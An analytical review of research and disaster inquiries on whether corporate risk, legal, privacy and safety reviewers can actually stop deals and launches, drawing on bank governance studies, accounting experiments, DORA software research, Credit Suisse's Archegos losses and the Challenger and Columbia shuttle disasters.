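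The bank's deputy chief risk officer told Mikes that he had once refused a loan to a sugar company in the United States, though it isn't clear that this happened at Bank E. The company's finances looked good, but it depended entirely on government subsidies, so he said no. Colleagues grumbled, and nobody congratulated him when the subsidies later ended and the company failed. The story shows a risk officer using a real veto against the wishes of the people who wanted the deal. It is also the kind of story a risk officer would remember, because events proved him right. He would have less reason to tell an interviewer about refusing a sound borrower, and might never have learned that the borrower was sound.

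Bank E's chief credit officer never held short meetings with the bankers who brought in deals, because he wanted to learn how they thought and when enthusiasm was likely to distort their judgement. He also told senior business colleagues which signs of trouble he was watching for, so that they knew he would cut back lending if those signs appeared. He seems to have had both an enabler's access to the business and a gatekeeper's power over it, which gave the bankers a chance to adjust their proposals before he had to refuse them.

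Bank E's risk officers thought that their counterparts at other banks spent their time reacting to problems, because they had no power to approve deals beforehand and too little influence over them. Mikes points out that Bank E's officers were praising themselves at their rivals' expense. But Bank E's risk function did act mainly before the bank committed its money, whereas much of the work at the other banks came afterwards.

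### Influence through tools

Risk managers can also gain influence by making things other people find useful. Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015) studied risk managers at two British banks over five years. According to the summary in *The dynamics of (dis)integrated risk management* (Arena, Arnaboldi and Palermo, 2017), some risk managers worked closely with front-line staff and relied on simple tools instead of sophisticated models. Others concentrated on compliance and regulatory requirements, for which they used formal, standardised tools.

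A risk manager can use a simple tool to influence many lenders' decisions, even without the power to refuse a loan. For example, a one-page form might ask lenders what would happen to a borrower if its largest customer left. Lenders who fill it in before they negotiate may drop the weakest proposals themselves, so the risk manager never has to refuse them. But lenders who badly want a deal can skip the form unless the bank has made it a condition of approval.

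One possible answer is to assign advising and policing to different groups of risk managers. Arena and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Kaplan and Mikes in which some risk functions balanced the two. Their own research, at two large organisations in Italy between 2004 and 2011, made them doubt that the roles coexist easily. Senior risk staff tended to specialise in one kind of work to secure or enlarge their place in the organisation. If so, a team asked to do both jobs may gradually choose the one that brings it more influence.

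### Company lawyers as cops, counsel and entrepreneurs

Lawyers can warn that a plan may be illegal, a threat that most risk staff lack. *Cops, Counsel, and Entrepreneurs*, by Nelson and Nielsen, draws on interviews from the 1990s with 42 lawyers employed by 22 large American corporations. It classes about 17% as cops, who police the business and stick to legal advice. Half were counsel, who mix legal and business advice, and 33% were entrepreneurs, who put business goals first and promote the legal department as a source of profit. Entrepreneurs are the closest to business enablers. Nelson and Nielsen found few signs of this type in studies of company lawyers from earlier decades, but they had no direct data on change over time.

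These percentages don't show that entrepreneurs had less power to refuse. A lawyer had to be able to say no to the business and go over managers' heads to count as a cop, but also had to avoid giving business advice. Entrepreneurs had to give business advice and promote the legal department, whether or not they could refuse. So a lawyer who met the entrepreneur conditions and could also say no and go over managers' heads would have counted as an entrepreneur. Nelson and Nielsen also stress that the same lawyer could play different roles on different occasions.

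The lawyer portrayed as the model cop was head of legal affairs at a chemical company and sat on its board. He often had to tell managers that the law did not allow their plans, but he added, "I can't forbid it." He could only warn them that they were breaking the law and might go to prison. The model counsel, who worked at a bank, said that lawyers officially lay out the risks and leave the decision to the business. In practice, he thought it was his job to make the decision and ensure that managers went along with it, and he admitted deceiving some of them to get his way. If both men described themselves accurately, the counsel, whose role was broader and more helpful, had the stronger veto in practice, though he got it partly through deception.

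Almost every lawyer could imagine going over managers' heads to stop a deal, but few could remember doing so. Managers may have seldom proposed anything clearly illegal, or may have dropped such plans as soon as a lawyer expressed doubt. The lawyers may also have overestimated their own courage. Half of them acknowledged that business people usually made the final decision about whether to take a legal risk, which suggests that the lawyers' power to stop a deal was strongest when the law was clear. For many product safety decisions, the law isn't clear because it sets no exact limit on acceptable risk.

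The interviews also support part of the case for enablers. One lawyer told Nelson and Nielsen that if the legal department came across as cops, business people would go elsewhere or "operate in the dark without lawyers". Others described managers who shopped around for the most lenient lawyer in the company. A strict reviewer can lose cases to a more lenient one without anyone overruling her. The obvious remedy is to assign a reviewer to each project so that managers can't choose their own.

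Where the lawyers sat also mattered. One who worked in a central legal department complained of having to "hunt down and chase and spy on" executives to find out what they were doing. Lawyers placed inside a business unit heard about questionable plans earlier, when they were easier to stop, but faced more pressure to agree with their colleagues. One general counsel had arranged for all the company's lawyers to report to him rather than to the business, and said he might resign if that changed. This would have protected them from direct orders from the business, but probably not from the wish to get on with the people they worked with every day.

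As at Fraser Bank, people who objected suffered for it. One lawyer, who said that in his company "it's a no-no to say no", had almost lost his job a few years earlier. An entrepreneurial lawyer described an older colleague, his former boss, as the conscience of the company, who was unpopular because he always played devil's advocate. A senior executive said the company had never considered this colleague for a post that would naturally have been his. The younger lawyer was not a neutral witness, since he expected to overtake his former boss and hoped to run the company one day. But his story still shows that at least one ambitious lawyer had learned that objecting could hurt his chances of promotion.

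Company lawyers may be more powerful now than when these interviews took place. The Practice's *The In-House Counsel Movement* (2016) describes steady growth in their power and prestige since 1989. But higher status doesn't necessarily lead to more refusals. The lawyers interviewed were already an elite group, 45% of whom ran their company's legal department, and few could remember stopping a deal over management's head.

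### Privacy staff and the people who build products

Studies of privacy staff differ sharply on how much influence they have. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers in the United States and Europe and found that the American ones often went further than the law required and had influence with senior executives. Waldman (2018), in *Designing Without Privacy*, interviewed engineers and other technologists at American technology companies, and lawyers who draft privacy notices. Few of the engineers could remember meeting individually with a lawyer or privacy specialist to discuss a design. Some had attended short group talks on security. Many thought of privacy as encryption, or as telling users what a company does with their data.

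The two accounts are compatible. A chief privacy officer can persuade the chief executive to adopt a strict policy that the engineers never hear about. Waldman argues that the product ends up reflecting the engineers' idea of privacy because they design it. On that view, a privacy officer's good relationship with executives does little for users unless something connects the policy to the design work, such as a release gate or regular meetings with engineers.

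Bamberger and Mulligan's research is the obvious work to weigh against Waldman's findings, which he presents as preliminary and partial. An engineer who never met a privacy specialist might still have worked on a product that one reviewed, if the product manager handled the paperwork. Engineers may also have forgotten a meeting, especially one that changed nothing. So Waldman's interviews are good evidence that privacy staff had little influence on everyday design, but weaker evidence that they couldn't have stopped a launch.

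Waldman also found that companies that had faced strong action from regulators were better at building privacy into design. This fits the security chiefs' habit of leading with compliance requirements, and may also partly explain the difference between the banks and the technology companies. However, outside pressure can produce paperwork instead of protection. In *Industry Unbound*, Waldman notes that technology companies have hired thousands of privacy professionals, and warns that people whose work consists of filling in checkboxes and prefilled reports may come to mistake this for obeying the law. This resembles what Meyer and Rowan called ceremonial inspection, except that here the inspectors themselves may believe that the ceremony is compliance.

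### Hearings and refusals

Interviews are a good way to learn how people get a hearing, because they know whom they approached and what worked. Interviews are much worse for establishing how often anyone refused. People may remember a refusal that events proved right and forget those that only caused annoyance, and they can't report plans that colleagues dropped for fear of a refusal. None of these studies counted how many proposals a control function examined, how many objections it raised, or how many of those objections stood.

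Bank E could probably have settled much of this from its own files. Every deal needed the risk function's signature, so a researcher could have compared each proposal as the bankers first submitted it with the version the bank approved, and counted the proposals they never resubmitted. Investigators with access to emails and minutes can do something similar for a single decision, as they did with Credit Suisse's risk function.

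## Statistical studies and experiments on independence and dual roles

Nobody seems to have published a large count of the launches or deals that control functions refused. Instead, researchers have compared how banks fared depending on how much standing their risk functions had. This evidence is indirect, because a bank can avoid losses without anyone refusing anything. But it covers many more companies than the interviews and doesn't depend on how risk officers describe themselves.

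### Stronger risk functions and smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk functions of 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Their index has six components. Four concern the chief risk officer (CRO): whether the bank had one, whether the CRO was an executive officer, whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board committee that oversees risk: whether any independent member had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than average.

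None of the six shows whether the risk officer could refuse a deal. The index measures rank and attention, which might go with a veto. The pay figures are partly guesswork. Companies have to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives, and the risk officer was among them in about 20% of cases. For the rest, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the risk officer earned slightly less than the fifth-best-paid executive.

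Ellul and Yerramilli mainly measure tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was typically 4.7%. Between 1995 and 2010, a bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index (roughly the difference between a middling bank and one in the top sixth) had 5.4% lower tail risk the following year. When they compared each bank only with itself at other times, the difference was 13.2%. By the larger estimate, a typical bank's average loss on the worst days would fall from 4.7% to about 4.1%, a useful but modest reduction.

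The differences were more striking during the financial crisis. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, and their return on assets was higher by 89% of the average. The second figure probably looks so large because average profits were low. Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about the size of these differences.

The study's most interesting result for the question of blocked launches appears in a 2011 draft but not in the 2012 version. Mortgage-backed securities without a government guarantee were at the centre of the crisis, so a strong risk function should have kept its bank from buying so many. The draft reported that banks with high scores held fewer of these securities and traded fewer derivatives. In the 2012 version, neither difference remains after controlling for the very largest banks, which held disproportionately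 more of both. Banks with stronger risk functions fared better, but there is no clear sign that they had avoided the trades that did the damage.

### Did the risk officer make the bank cautious?

The obvious objection is reverse causation. A cautious bank may take few risks and also appoint a powerful risk officer, who then gets credit for caution that already existed. Alternatively, a bank may hire a strong risk officer because it plans to take large risks, which would make risk officers look less useful than they are.

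Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of both. Banks with thinner capital and bigger derivatives businesses tended to score higher on the index, which fits the second story. But banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions in the following decade, and didn't strengthen them any faster than other banks. This looks more like a fixed culture than learning from experience.

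The association with tail risk survived when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any part of its culture that never changes. But a bank that becomes more cautious might cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year, without the promotion causing the cut. To address this, they needed something that would strengthen a bank's risk function without otherwise affecting its risks. They used the average improvement at other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000, on the theory that banks copy their peers. The association survived this test too. However, banks of similar size also tend to have similar businesses and supervisors, so their reforms may reflect pressures that affected risk directly. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changing appetites for risk can't explain the whole result, and they concede that the effect of a stronger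 risk function is very difficult to separate from the effect of a changing appetite for risk.

They also split the index into the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of the board's oversight. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with better board oversight, while higher profits were associated mainly with higher relative pay for the risk officer. Over the longer period, neither part alone was reliably associated with tail risk when each bank was compared with itself over time. So the study supports having a strong risk function overall, but gives much weaker evidence that a company can get the same benefit by promoting one person.

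### Who the risk officer reports to

The reporting line bears more directly on who can overrule whom. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined American banks' returns to shareholders between July 2007 and December 2008. They had basic data on 372 banks and reporting-line details for 85 of the larger ones, which lost 26% of their value on average.

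After adjusting for size, capital and other features, Aebi and colleagues found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board returned about 24 percentage points more than other banks. Banks whose officer reported to the chief executive returned about 28 points less. Profits showed the same pattern. This is consistent with the explanation that a chief executive who wants growth can ignore a subordinate's objection, which the board would hear directly if the officer reported to it.

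But only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so a few unusual banks could produce much of the difference between the two groups. The other 72 either had no risk officer or had one who reported to someone else. It is odd that the banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did so much worse than those 72. Perhaps a risk officer without independence gives a bank false confidence, but it is at least as likely that the six banks differed in some way that the adjustments missed.

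Aebi and colleagues measured the reporting lines in 2006, before the losses, so the losses can't have caused the reporting lines. The result also held after they accounted for how each bank had fared in the 1998 crisis. They couldn't rule out a hidden cause, such as a cautious culture, and they acknowledge that no valid instrument was available, such as the peer reforms that Ellul and Yerramilli used.

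Some of their other results cast doubt on easy reforms. Giving the risk officer a seat on the executive board made no detectable difference. Banks with a board risk committee had worse returns unless the committee met often. In the main estimates, it had to meet six or seven times a year for returns to match those of banks without one, but these committees averaged about four meetings. Banks with more independent directors did no better, and in some comparisons did worse. Aebi and colleagues suspect that boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. If so, reporting directly to the board helps a risk officer only when the board is willing to give up some profit. They also warn that their preferred arrangement, in which the risk officer and the chief executive both report to the board, may cost a bank money in normal years.

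### When the law required a risk officer

Causation would be easier to test if some banks were forced to strengthen their risk functions, whether or not they were cautious. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 came close to creating that test. It required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used the law to study 94 banks from 2005 to 2015.

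The first method compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already met its requirements. If risk officers reduce risk, risk should have fallen further in the first group. The second method compared banks just above each size threshold with similar banks just below it, which the requirement did not cover. Neither method showed that the committee reduced risk. The first gave weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer increased risk, and the second showed no effect.

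Risk fell across the industry after the law passed, including at banks that did not gain a risk officer. A before-and-after study of only the banks that gained one would have credited the officer with that fall. Similarly, if a company renames its safety team and then reports fewer incidents, that alone doesn't show that the change caused the drop.

The result seems to contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues regard the two studies as complementary because they measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli scored the strength of each bank's risk function and counted a wide range of officials as chief risk officers, so every bank in their sample had one by 2008. Balasubramanyan and colleagues required the word "risk" in the officer's title and tested only whether a bank had such an officer. The law also required the officer to report to both the chief executive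 and the risk committee, but the researchers couldn't check this from public documents.

A bank that is required to appoint a risk officer can still deny that officer any real power. The researchers in both studies considered this possibility, which is a form of the decoupling Meyer and Rowan described. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite a 2015 study by Hines and Peters, who concluded that even the risk committees financial institutions formed voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic. Banks did write about risk more often, with the word appearing an average of 170 times in a bank's annual filing in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

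Few American banks are close to the $50 billion threshold, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Dodd-Frank also introduced stress tests and trading restrictions, which may have masked the effect of one new executive. The findings are weak evidence about banks that choose to give a risk officer real authority.

### Risk officers who rebranded themselves

One study examines a change similar to the one from gatekeeper to enabler. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) asked why banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives soared after many of them had appointed chief risk officers. They suggest that the risk experts favoured derivatives because they arrived with an agenda of maximizing returns for a given amount of risk. They also suggest that the appointment itself may have reassured other managers, who then became less cautious. Psychologists call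 this second effect moral licensing, in which people who have just done something responsible feel freer to act less responsibly.

Pernell explains the first reason in a press release carried by Newswise. During the 1990s boom, some banks wondered why they needed powerful risk managers. The risk officers "rebranded themselves" and set out to raise profits by trimming the safety margins that banks kept below their permitted limits. On this account, the new role made risk officers reluctant to object to the risky product and also gave them a reason to promote it.

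The study's statistics concern appointments, though, and the rebranding is an explanation for the pattern they show. According to the press release, JP Morgan's credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a chief risk officer, and 2008. But the whole market was booming, and a bank that planned to expand in derivatives had good reason to appoint someone who understood them. Derivatives are also a doubtful measure of danger, since banks use some of them as insurance. Ellul and Yerramilli, who studied roughly the same years, found that banks that traded more derivatives had, if anything, slightly lower tail risk. Strong risk officers may have approved more derivatives while their banks still had fewer disastrous days.

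### Serving a manager and reporting on the same manager

A business-unit controller is an accountant inside a company division who helps the division's manager make decisions and also reports its results to head office, which uses them to judge the manager. A safety engineer who works with a product team and also reports on it to a central safety department is in much the same position.

In *Balancing the dual responsibilities of business unit controllers*, Maas and Matějka (2009) surveyed 134 controllers. Those whose jobs put more emphasis on their duty to head office reported more role conflict, meaning that people made incompatible demands on them, and more uncertainty about their role. Both were associated with more misreporting of data in the division. This complicates the simple expectation that controllers will report more honestly if the company puts more emphasis on their duty to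 head office.

Maas and Matějka had predicted this from field interviews, and it makes sense because a controller told to police a manager still needs that manager's cooperation for the rest of the job. Bending the figures a little is one way to avoid conflict. A company worried that its enablers are too lenient might therefore make things worse by giving approval duties to engineers who still depend on the product team for information, companionship and good performance reviews. It would do better to change whom they depend on, or to give the approval duties to someone else.

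The survey can't show whether the emphasis on control came first, because head office may stress control at divisions whose figures it already distrusts. The finding also doesn't mean that an emphasis on control increases misreporting overall, since it may deter some misreporting directly. The controllers were describing their own divisions, and people who tolerate false figures may not admit it in a questionnaire.

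Experiments can address the question of which came first. In *Why business unit controllers bias accounting figures*, 136 management accountants played a controller whose division's managers pressed for easier budget targets. Some had taken part in the division's strategic and operational decisions, and others had not. Taking part made accountants give in more often if they scored high on Machiavellianism, a measure of willingness to manipulate others for personal advantage, but made them harder to pressure if they scored low.

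This result doesn't fully support either side of the argument about enablers. Close involvement with the business seems to corrupt some reviewers and strengthen others, so an average could hide both effects. If the result holds for safety teams, a company should care a good deal about whom it places inside product teams. But the pressure came from imaginary managers, who could not block an accountant's promotion or exclude them from meetings. Real pressure might wear down the scrupulous accountants too. *Why Controllers Compromise on their Fiduciary Duties* (2016) cites several earlier studies in which controllers were inclined to misreport under pressure from their managers, even though their profession's norms forbid it.

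### Auditors who also advise

Internal auditors are supposed to be more independent than controllers, but many now also give advice. In an experiment published in 2000, Brody and Lowe tested how this advisory role affects their judgement. Internal auditors imagined that they were advising their company on an acquisition, and judged how likely it was that some of the inventory was obsolete. Their judgements leaned towards the answer that suited their company's position as buyer or seller.

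The auditors had no bonus at stake and nobody was pressing them, so a helpful role may bias how a reviewer reads the facts, even before the reviewer has to decide whether to speak up. This bias would be hard to detect from the outside, because a safety reviewer who honestly concludes that a product is safe enough raises no objection for an executive to override.

The experiment is weaker evidence against enablers than it first appears. Someone who advises the buyer in a negotiation faces an opposing party, and taking the company's side is arguably part of the job. Safety reviewers face a dispute inside the company, where the product team wants to launch and the company as a whole may lose from a bad launch. Loyalty to the company could therefore make them stricter. The danger is that they come to identify with the product team instead, which is easier if they work with it every day.

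### Software releases and outside approval

The strongest statistical case for lighter approval requirements comes from software. DORA, a long-running research programme, surveys people who build and run software about how their organisations release it. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported that teams that needed approval from an outside body, such as a senior manager or a change board, delivered software more slowly, and that their changes failed just as often as other teams' did. Later DORA reports reached much the same conclusion, and the researchers recommend review by colleagues on the team, backed by automated tests.

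A safety gate run by an outside board that meets once a week and reads summaries will probably approve nearly everything, like the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. It would then mostly add delay.

The same objection applies to the surveys as to the bank studies. Companies may impose outside approval on their most fragile systems, or after a run of bad releases, so the boards start with harder cases. If the changes they review fail no more often than average, the boards may be doing some good. The respondents also have to wait for approval, which may bias them against it.

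The larger difficulty is how this research defines failure. It counts a change as failed if the change disrupts a service and needs a prompt repair, such as restoring the previous version. These failures are frequent and show up quickly, and the team can undo them. Accepting a few more of them in exchange for speed is reasonable because the team learns something from each one.

Rare and irreversible harms would barely affect the failure rate. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes. Fifty fail and cost $2,000 each to repair, and one leaks private records at a cost of $10 million. An outside reviewer who stops only the leak reduces the failure rate from 5.1% to 5.0%, too small a change for a survey to detect, but prevents 99% of the losses. A real reviewer might miss the leak too. Because the failure rate would look almost the same either way, the DORA finding doesn't show whether such a reviewer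 is useful. It is a good reason not to send every small change to a safety team, but it does little to justify letting a product team decide alone whether to release something it can't recall.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have labeled some reviewers "enablers" and others "gatekeepers" and then measured how many launches each group blocked. Experiments on responsible AI teams are scarce. The bank studies examine differences in a risk officer's rank or reporting line, or whether the bank has a risk officer at all, and the accounting studies examine differences in duties and involvement.

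A simple experiment could test whether calling reviewers partners makes them less likely to block a launch. Researchers could give professional reviewers the same launch file, with a serious flaw in it, and tell half of them that they were the product team's partners and the other half that they were its approvers. Separately, they could vary whether the launch required the reviewer's signature. If partners refused less often than approvers with the same powers, the label itself would matter. If only the signature rule made a difference, companies could change the label without making refusals less likely.

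Such an experiment would need nearly 400 reviewers in each group, several times as many as took part in the controller experiment, to have a good chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 50% to 40%. Even then, the reviewers would be refusing strangers in a hypothetical case. A field study could compare what happened to objections before and after companies renamed their safety teams with what happened over the same period at similar companies that didn't. Researchers would need access to the companies' records of objections and overrides.

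## Inquiries into disasters where a safety or risk function did not stop the decision

Official investigators can often trace an objection from the person who raised it to the people who set it aside. The collapse of the American investment firm Archegos Capital Management in March 2021 cost the bank Credit Suisse about $5.5 billion. Lawyers for a committee of the bank's directors then held more than 80 interviews and collected over 10 million documents and other records. The case is relevant because at least one commentator blamed a chief risk officer who wanted her staff to be more commercial.

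### Credit Suisse and the limits nobody enforced

Archegos bet on share prices through swaps, contracts under which Credit Suisse paid it any gains on a block of shares and collected any losses. The bank held a deposit, called margin, in case Archegos couldn't pay. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) describes how, in 2019, Archegos asked for better terms and the bank cut its standard margin on swaps from an average of about 20% to 7.5%. If a $100 million position then fell by 30% and Archegos couldn't pay, the bank would lose $22.5 million instead of $10 million. The deposit also stayed the same in dollars when share prices rose, so it covered a smaller part of each position.

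The bank's credit risk department, which was independent of the traders, set limits on the bank's exposure to Archegos. Any trade that would breach the main limit needed the department's approval in advance, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), in which the UK regulator fined two of the bank's subsidiaries £87 million. On paper, the department therefore had a formal veto, and such a trade would not go ahead by default.

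By August 2020, the bank's exposure was just under $530 million, against a main limit of $20 million. Staff had stopped trusting the exposure figure after the bank changed the calculation, but a second measure, the estimated loss in a severe market crash, had reached $828 million in July against a limit of $250 million.

Much of the bank's response was to loosen the limits. The traders' side argued for a milder test, and the risk department agreed to assume a 20% fall in share prices in developed markets instead of 30%. That still left Archegos at almost twice its limit. In October, senior risk managers approved a temporary exception the day they received the request. Credit risk staff in London had identified drawbacks, but the Prudential Regulation Authority found that nobody had told those managers. Early in 2021, the risk department lowered Archegos's credit rating while recommending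 that its main limit be raised to $50 million, five times the bank's guideline for a client with the new rating.

In September 2020, the credit risk analyst who covered Archegos complained to his supervisor about the traders' own risk team, which was supposed to be the first check on the client. He wrote that a salesperson was running the team while still learning the job, and that everyone he trusted to "have a backbone" had left. His supervisor agreed. When they raised the matter with the team again, its staff told them that progress was being made.

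In February and March 2021, people at the bank worked with five different figures for the extra margin Archegos should post.

| Extra margin | Where the figure came from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | The rules that already applied to Archegos's ordinary share trading | The head of the traders' risk team apparently never told the risk department |
| About $1.3 billion | A milder proposal by the traders' risk team | Archegos ignored it |
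| $1 billion | The credit risk department | The traders' side said this was "pretty much asking them to move their business" |
| $750 million | The traders' side | Archegos agreed to $500 million, mostly money it already had at the bank |
| $250 million | A fallback set by a senior oversight committee | The bank never collected it |

Senior colleagues accepted part of what the analyst wanted and set no firm deadline, rather than overrule him outright. The oversight committee, which the bank had created after losing $214 million on another fund, discussed Archegos in September 2020 and did not return to it for nearly six months. The committee could refer a matter to higher executives only if its members disagreed, and they did not. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer could not remember hearing of Archegos before 24 March 2021, two days before the bank declared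 it in default.

Requiring the risk department's approval did not help either. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion in margin that had built up as its shares rose. The traders' risk team and the credit risk department both had to approve each payment, and both did. The bank owed the money under its contract, so it could not simply refuse. But the contract also let it demand more margin at three days' notice, and it never did.

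Even a clear instruction to stop can fail if it does not reach whoever carries out the transaction. On 12 March, Archegos asked to extend more than $13 billion of swaps for two years. The traders' risk team told a trader to hold off, but a junior employee in the back office had already booked the extension, and another trader confirmed it without knowing about the instruction. The mistake made little difference, because the swaps would have run until after the default even without the extension.

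Other clients besides Archegos also exceeded their limits. In October 2020, the bank's internal auditors found 180 open breaches caused by new trading or collateral activity. These had been open for an average of 47 days, and the bank had no set timetable for ending them. If staff can leave a breach open for months while they discuss it, the risk department can do little more than advise them to follow the limit.

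### Did the commercial role cause the failure?

The claim that the risk function's role changed comes from *Credit Suisse board knew about cumulative risk weaknesses*, a commentary by a Thomson Reuters regulatory expert. It says that Lara Warner, who ran risk and compliance, pushed both to be "more commercially focused" and aligned them more closely with the business, and that more than 20 of the bank's most experienced risk managers left in the reorganisation. It also says that Warner and the head of the board's risk committee overruled risk staff in Asia who had serious reservations about a $160 million loan to Greensill, a finance company that later collapsed. If this is true, Greensill is a clearer case of an override than Archegos, but the commentary names no sources for these claims.

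Some of the committee's findings fit this account. Of the 94 managing directors in the risk function in 2019, 37 had left by the end of March 2021, most of them involuntarily. Credit risk staff also defended exceptions for Archegos in commercial terms, saying it was a "significant relationship" that a sudden increase in margin could irreversibly damage. A reviewer who identified with the business might well argue this way.

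Other findings fit less well. The committee linked the departures to cost cutting, which can weaken a risk function whatever it is called. An analyst in the traders' risk team covered about 100 clients, up from 15 to 20 in his previous job. A reviewer with that many clients may approve things simply for lack of time, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. The salesperson the analyst complained about led the traders' own risk team, not the independent department Warner ran. The bank had also been lenient with Archegos for years. The Archegos founder's earlier fund pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2012, but when the bank finally reviewed the relationship in 2015, nobody in risk, compliance or legal raised a concern.

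The timing also makes it harder to blame the merger of risk and compliance. Nicodemus (2020) reported the merger at the end of July 2020, when Archegos had already been far over its main limit for months. Warner's push for a commercial outlook may have begun earlier. Its most plausible link to the failure is that it drove out or discouraged people who would have insisted on the limits, but the evidence doesn't separate this from the effect of cutting costs.

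The inquiry also had a built-in weakness, since four of the bank's directors oversaw it. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* points out that US rules required a board or chief executive to review quarterly reports on risk exposure, and that the committee's findings do not mention this duty. The UK regulator's later account relies on the committee for many of its facts, so it is not fully independent.

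*Slammed by significant Archegos losses, Credit Suisse shakes up its executive ranks* (Förster, Winters and colleagues, 2021) reported that Warner left in April 2021 along with the head of the investment bank. According to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos*, the bank removed nine executives, penalised 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay. Those dismissed included risk staff as well as traders. Reviewers who give way to the business face penalties like these only if a disaster follows, such as a client's default.

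### Challenger and the burden of proof

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident questioned nearly everyone involved in the decision to launch.

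Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had to certify in writing that they were ready to fly. On the evening before the launch, its engineers recommended waiting until the seals were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for the launch was 26°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so Thiokol effectively had a veto at that point.

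Thiokol's managers gave up the veto during a private discussion that lasted about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then asked Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended launching. In his account, published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly recalls Mason asking in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly.

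Lund attributed his change of mind to a reversed burden of proof, although the remark about hats seems to show that a reviewer's role affects his judgement. When the commission's chairman asked him why he had changed his mind when he changed his hat, he said that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the company couldn't. On his account, the default had changed without anyone announcing it. He had reason to prefer this explanation to admitting that he had deferred to his boss, and the commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. But Boisjoly, who opposed the launch throughout, also said the burden of proof had been reversed.

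The engineers could not have met that burden even though they were right. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that five of the joints held that day, so a proof that all would fail would have been wrong. The records of earlier flights were also ambiguous, because gas had leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F.

Once Thiokol's managers had changed their position, the objection had almost no chance of stopping the launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay. NASA managers there told him that it was not his concern and that they would pass on his views in an advisory capacity. The launch director and the two most senior shuttle officials testified that they had not heard about Thiokol's objections before the launch.

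After a seal was seriously damaged on a flight in 1985, the manager of NASA's booster project imposed a formal constraint that blocked later launches unless it was waived. It gave very little protection, because he could waive it himself without telling anyone. He did so for six flights in a row, and the officials above him didn't know the constraint existed.

NASA also had safety staff, but nobody thought to invite them to the call. In a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program", the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described how little independence they had. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality,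 and another spent a tenth.

NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, though nobody had recast its safety staff as partners of the business. Several safety offices then shrank or reorganised, apparently because managers thought that routine flights needed less checking. In 1983, the director of safety at the Johnson Space Center submitted a change that ended the duty to report flight safety problems to the next level of management. He later said he had wanted to streamline the system because the old requirements were not productive for operational flights. Google's launch reviewers pruned their checklist for similar reasons. Pruning is sensible when the people doing it know which steps matter, but the safety director removed one that mattered a great deal.

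In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed the idea that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She argued that they mostly followed NASA's rules, and that damage to the seals had come to look acceptable because each flight returned safely, a process she called the normalization of deviance. The commission's account has nevertheless "dominated discourse about Challenger", according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center.

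On Vaughan's account, a veto for the safety office would have helped only if its staff still saw the damage as a warning, and there is reason to doubt that they did. More than half of the shuttle's flights from the tenth onwards had damage or leaks at these seals, but Marshall's quality staff never plotted the trend. Their director said afterwards that, once someone assembled the data, it "just jumps off the page at you". The staff also repeatedly listed the joint as having a working backup when it did not.

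### Columbia and the 737 MAX

After the 1986 Challenger disaster, NASA created a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's Administrator. In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that year that the safety organisation still depended on the shuttle programme for resources and could not carry out its own detailed analyses. The direct reporting line was much less effective because the programme under review funded its reviewers.

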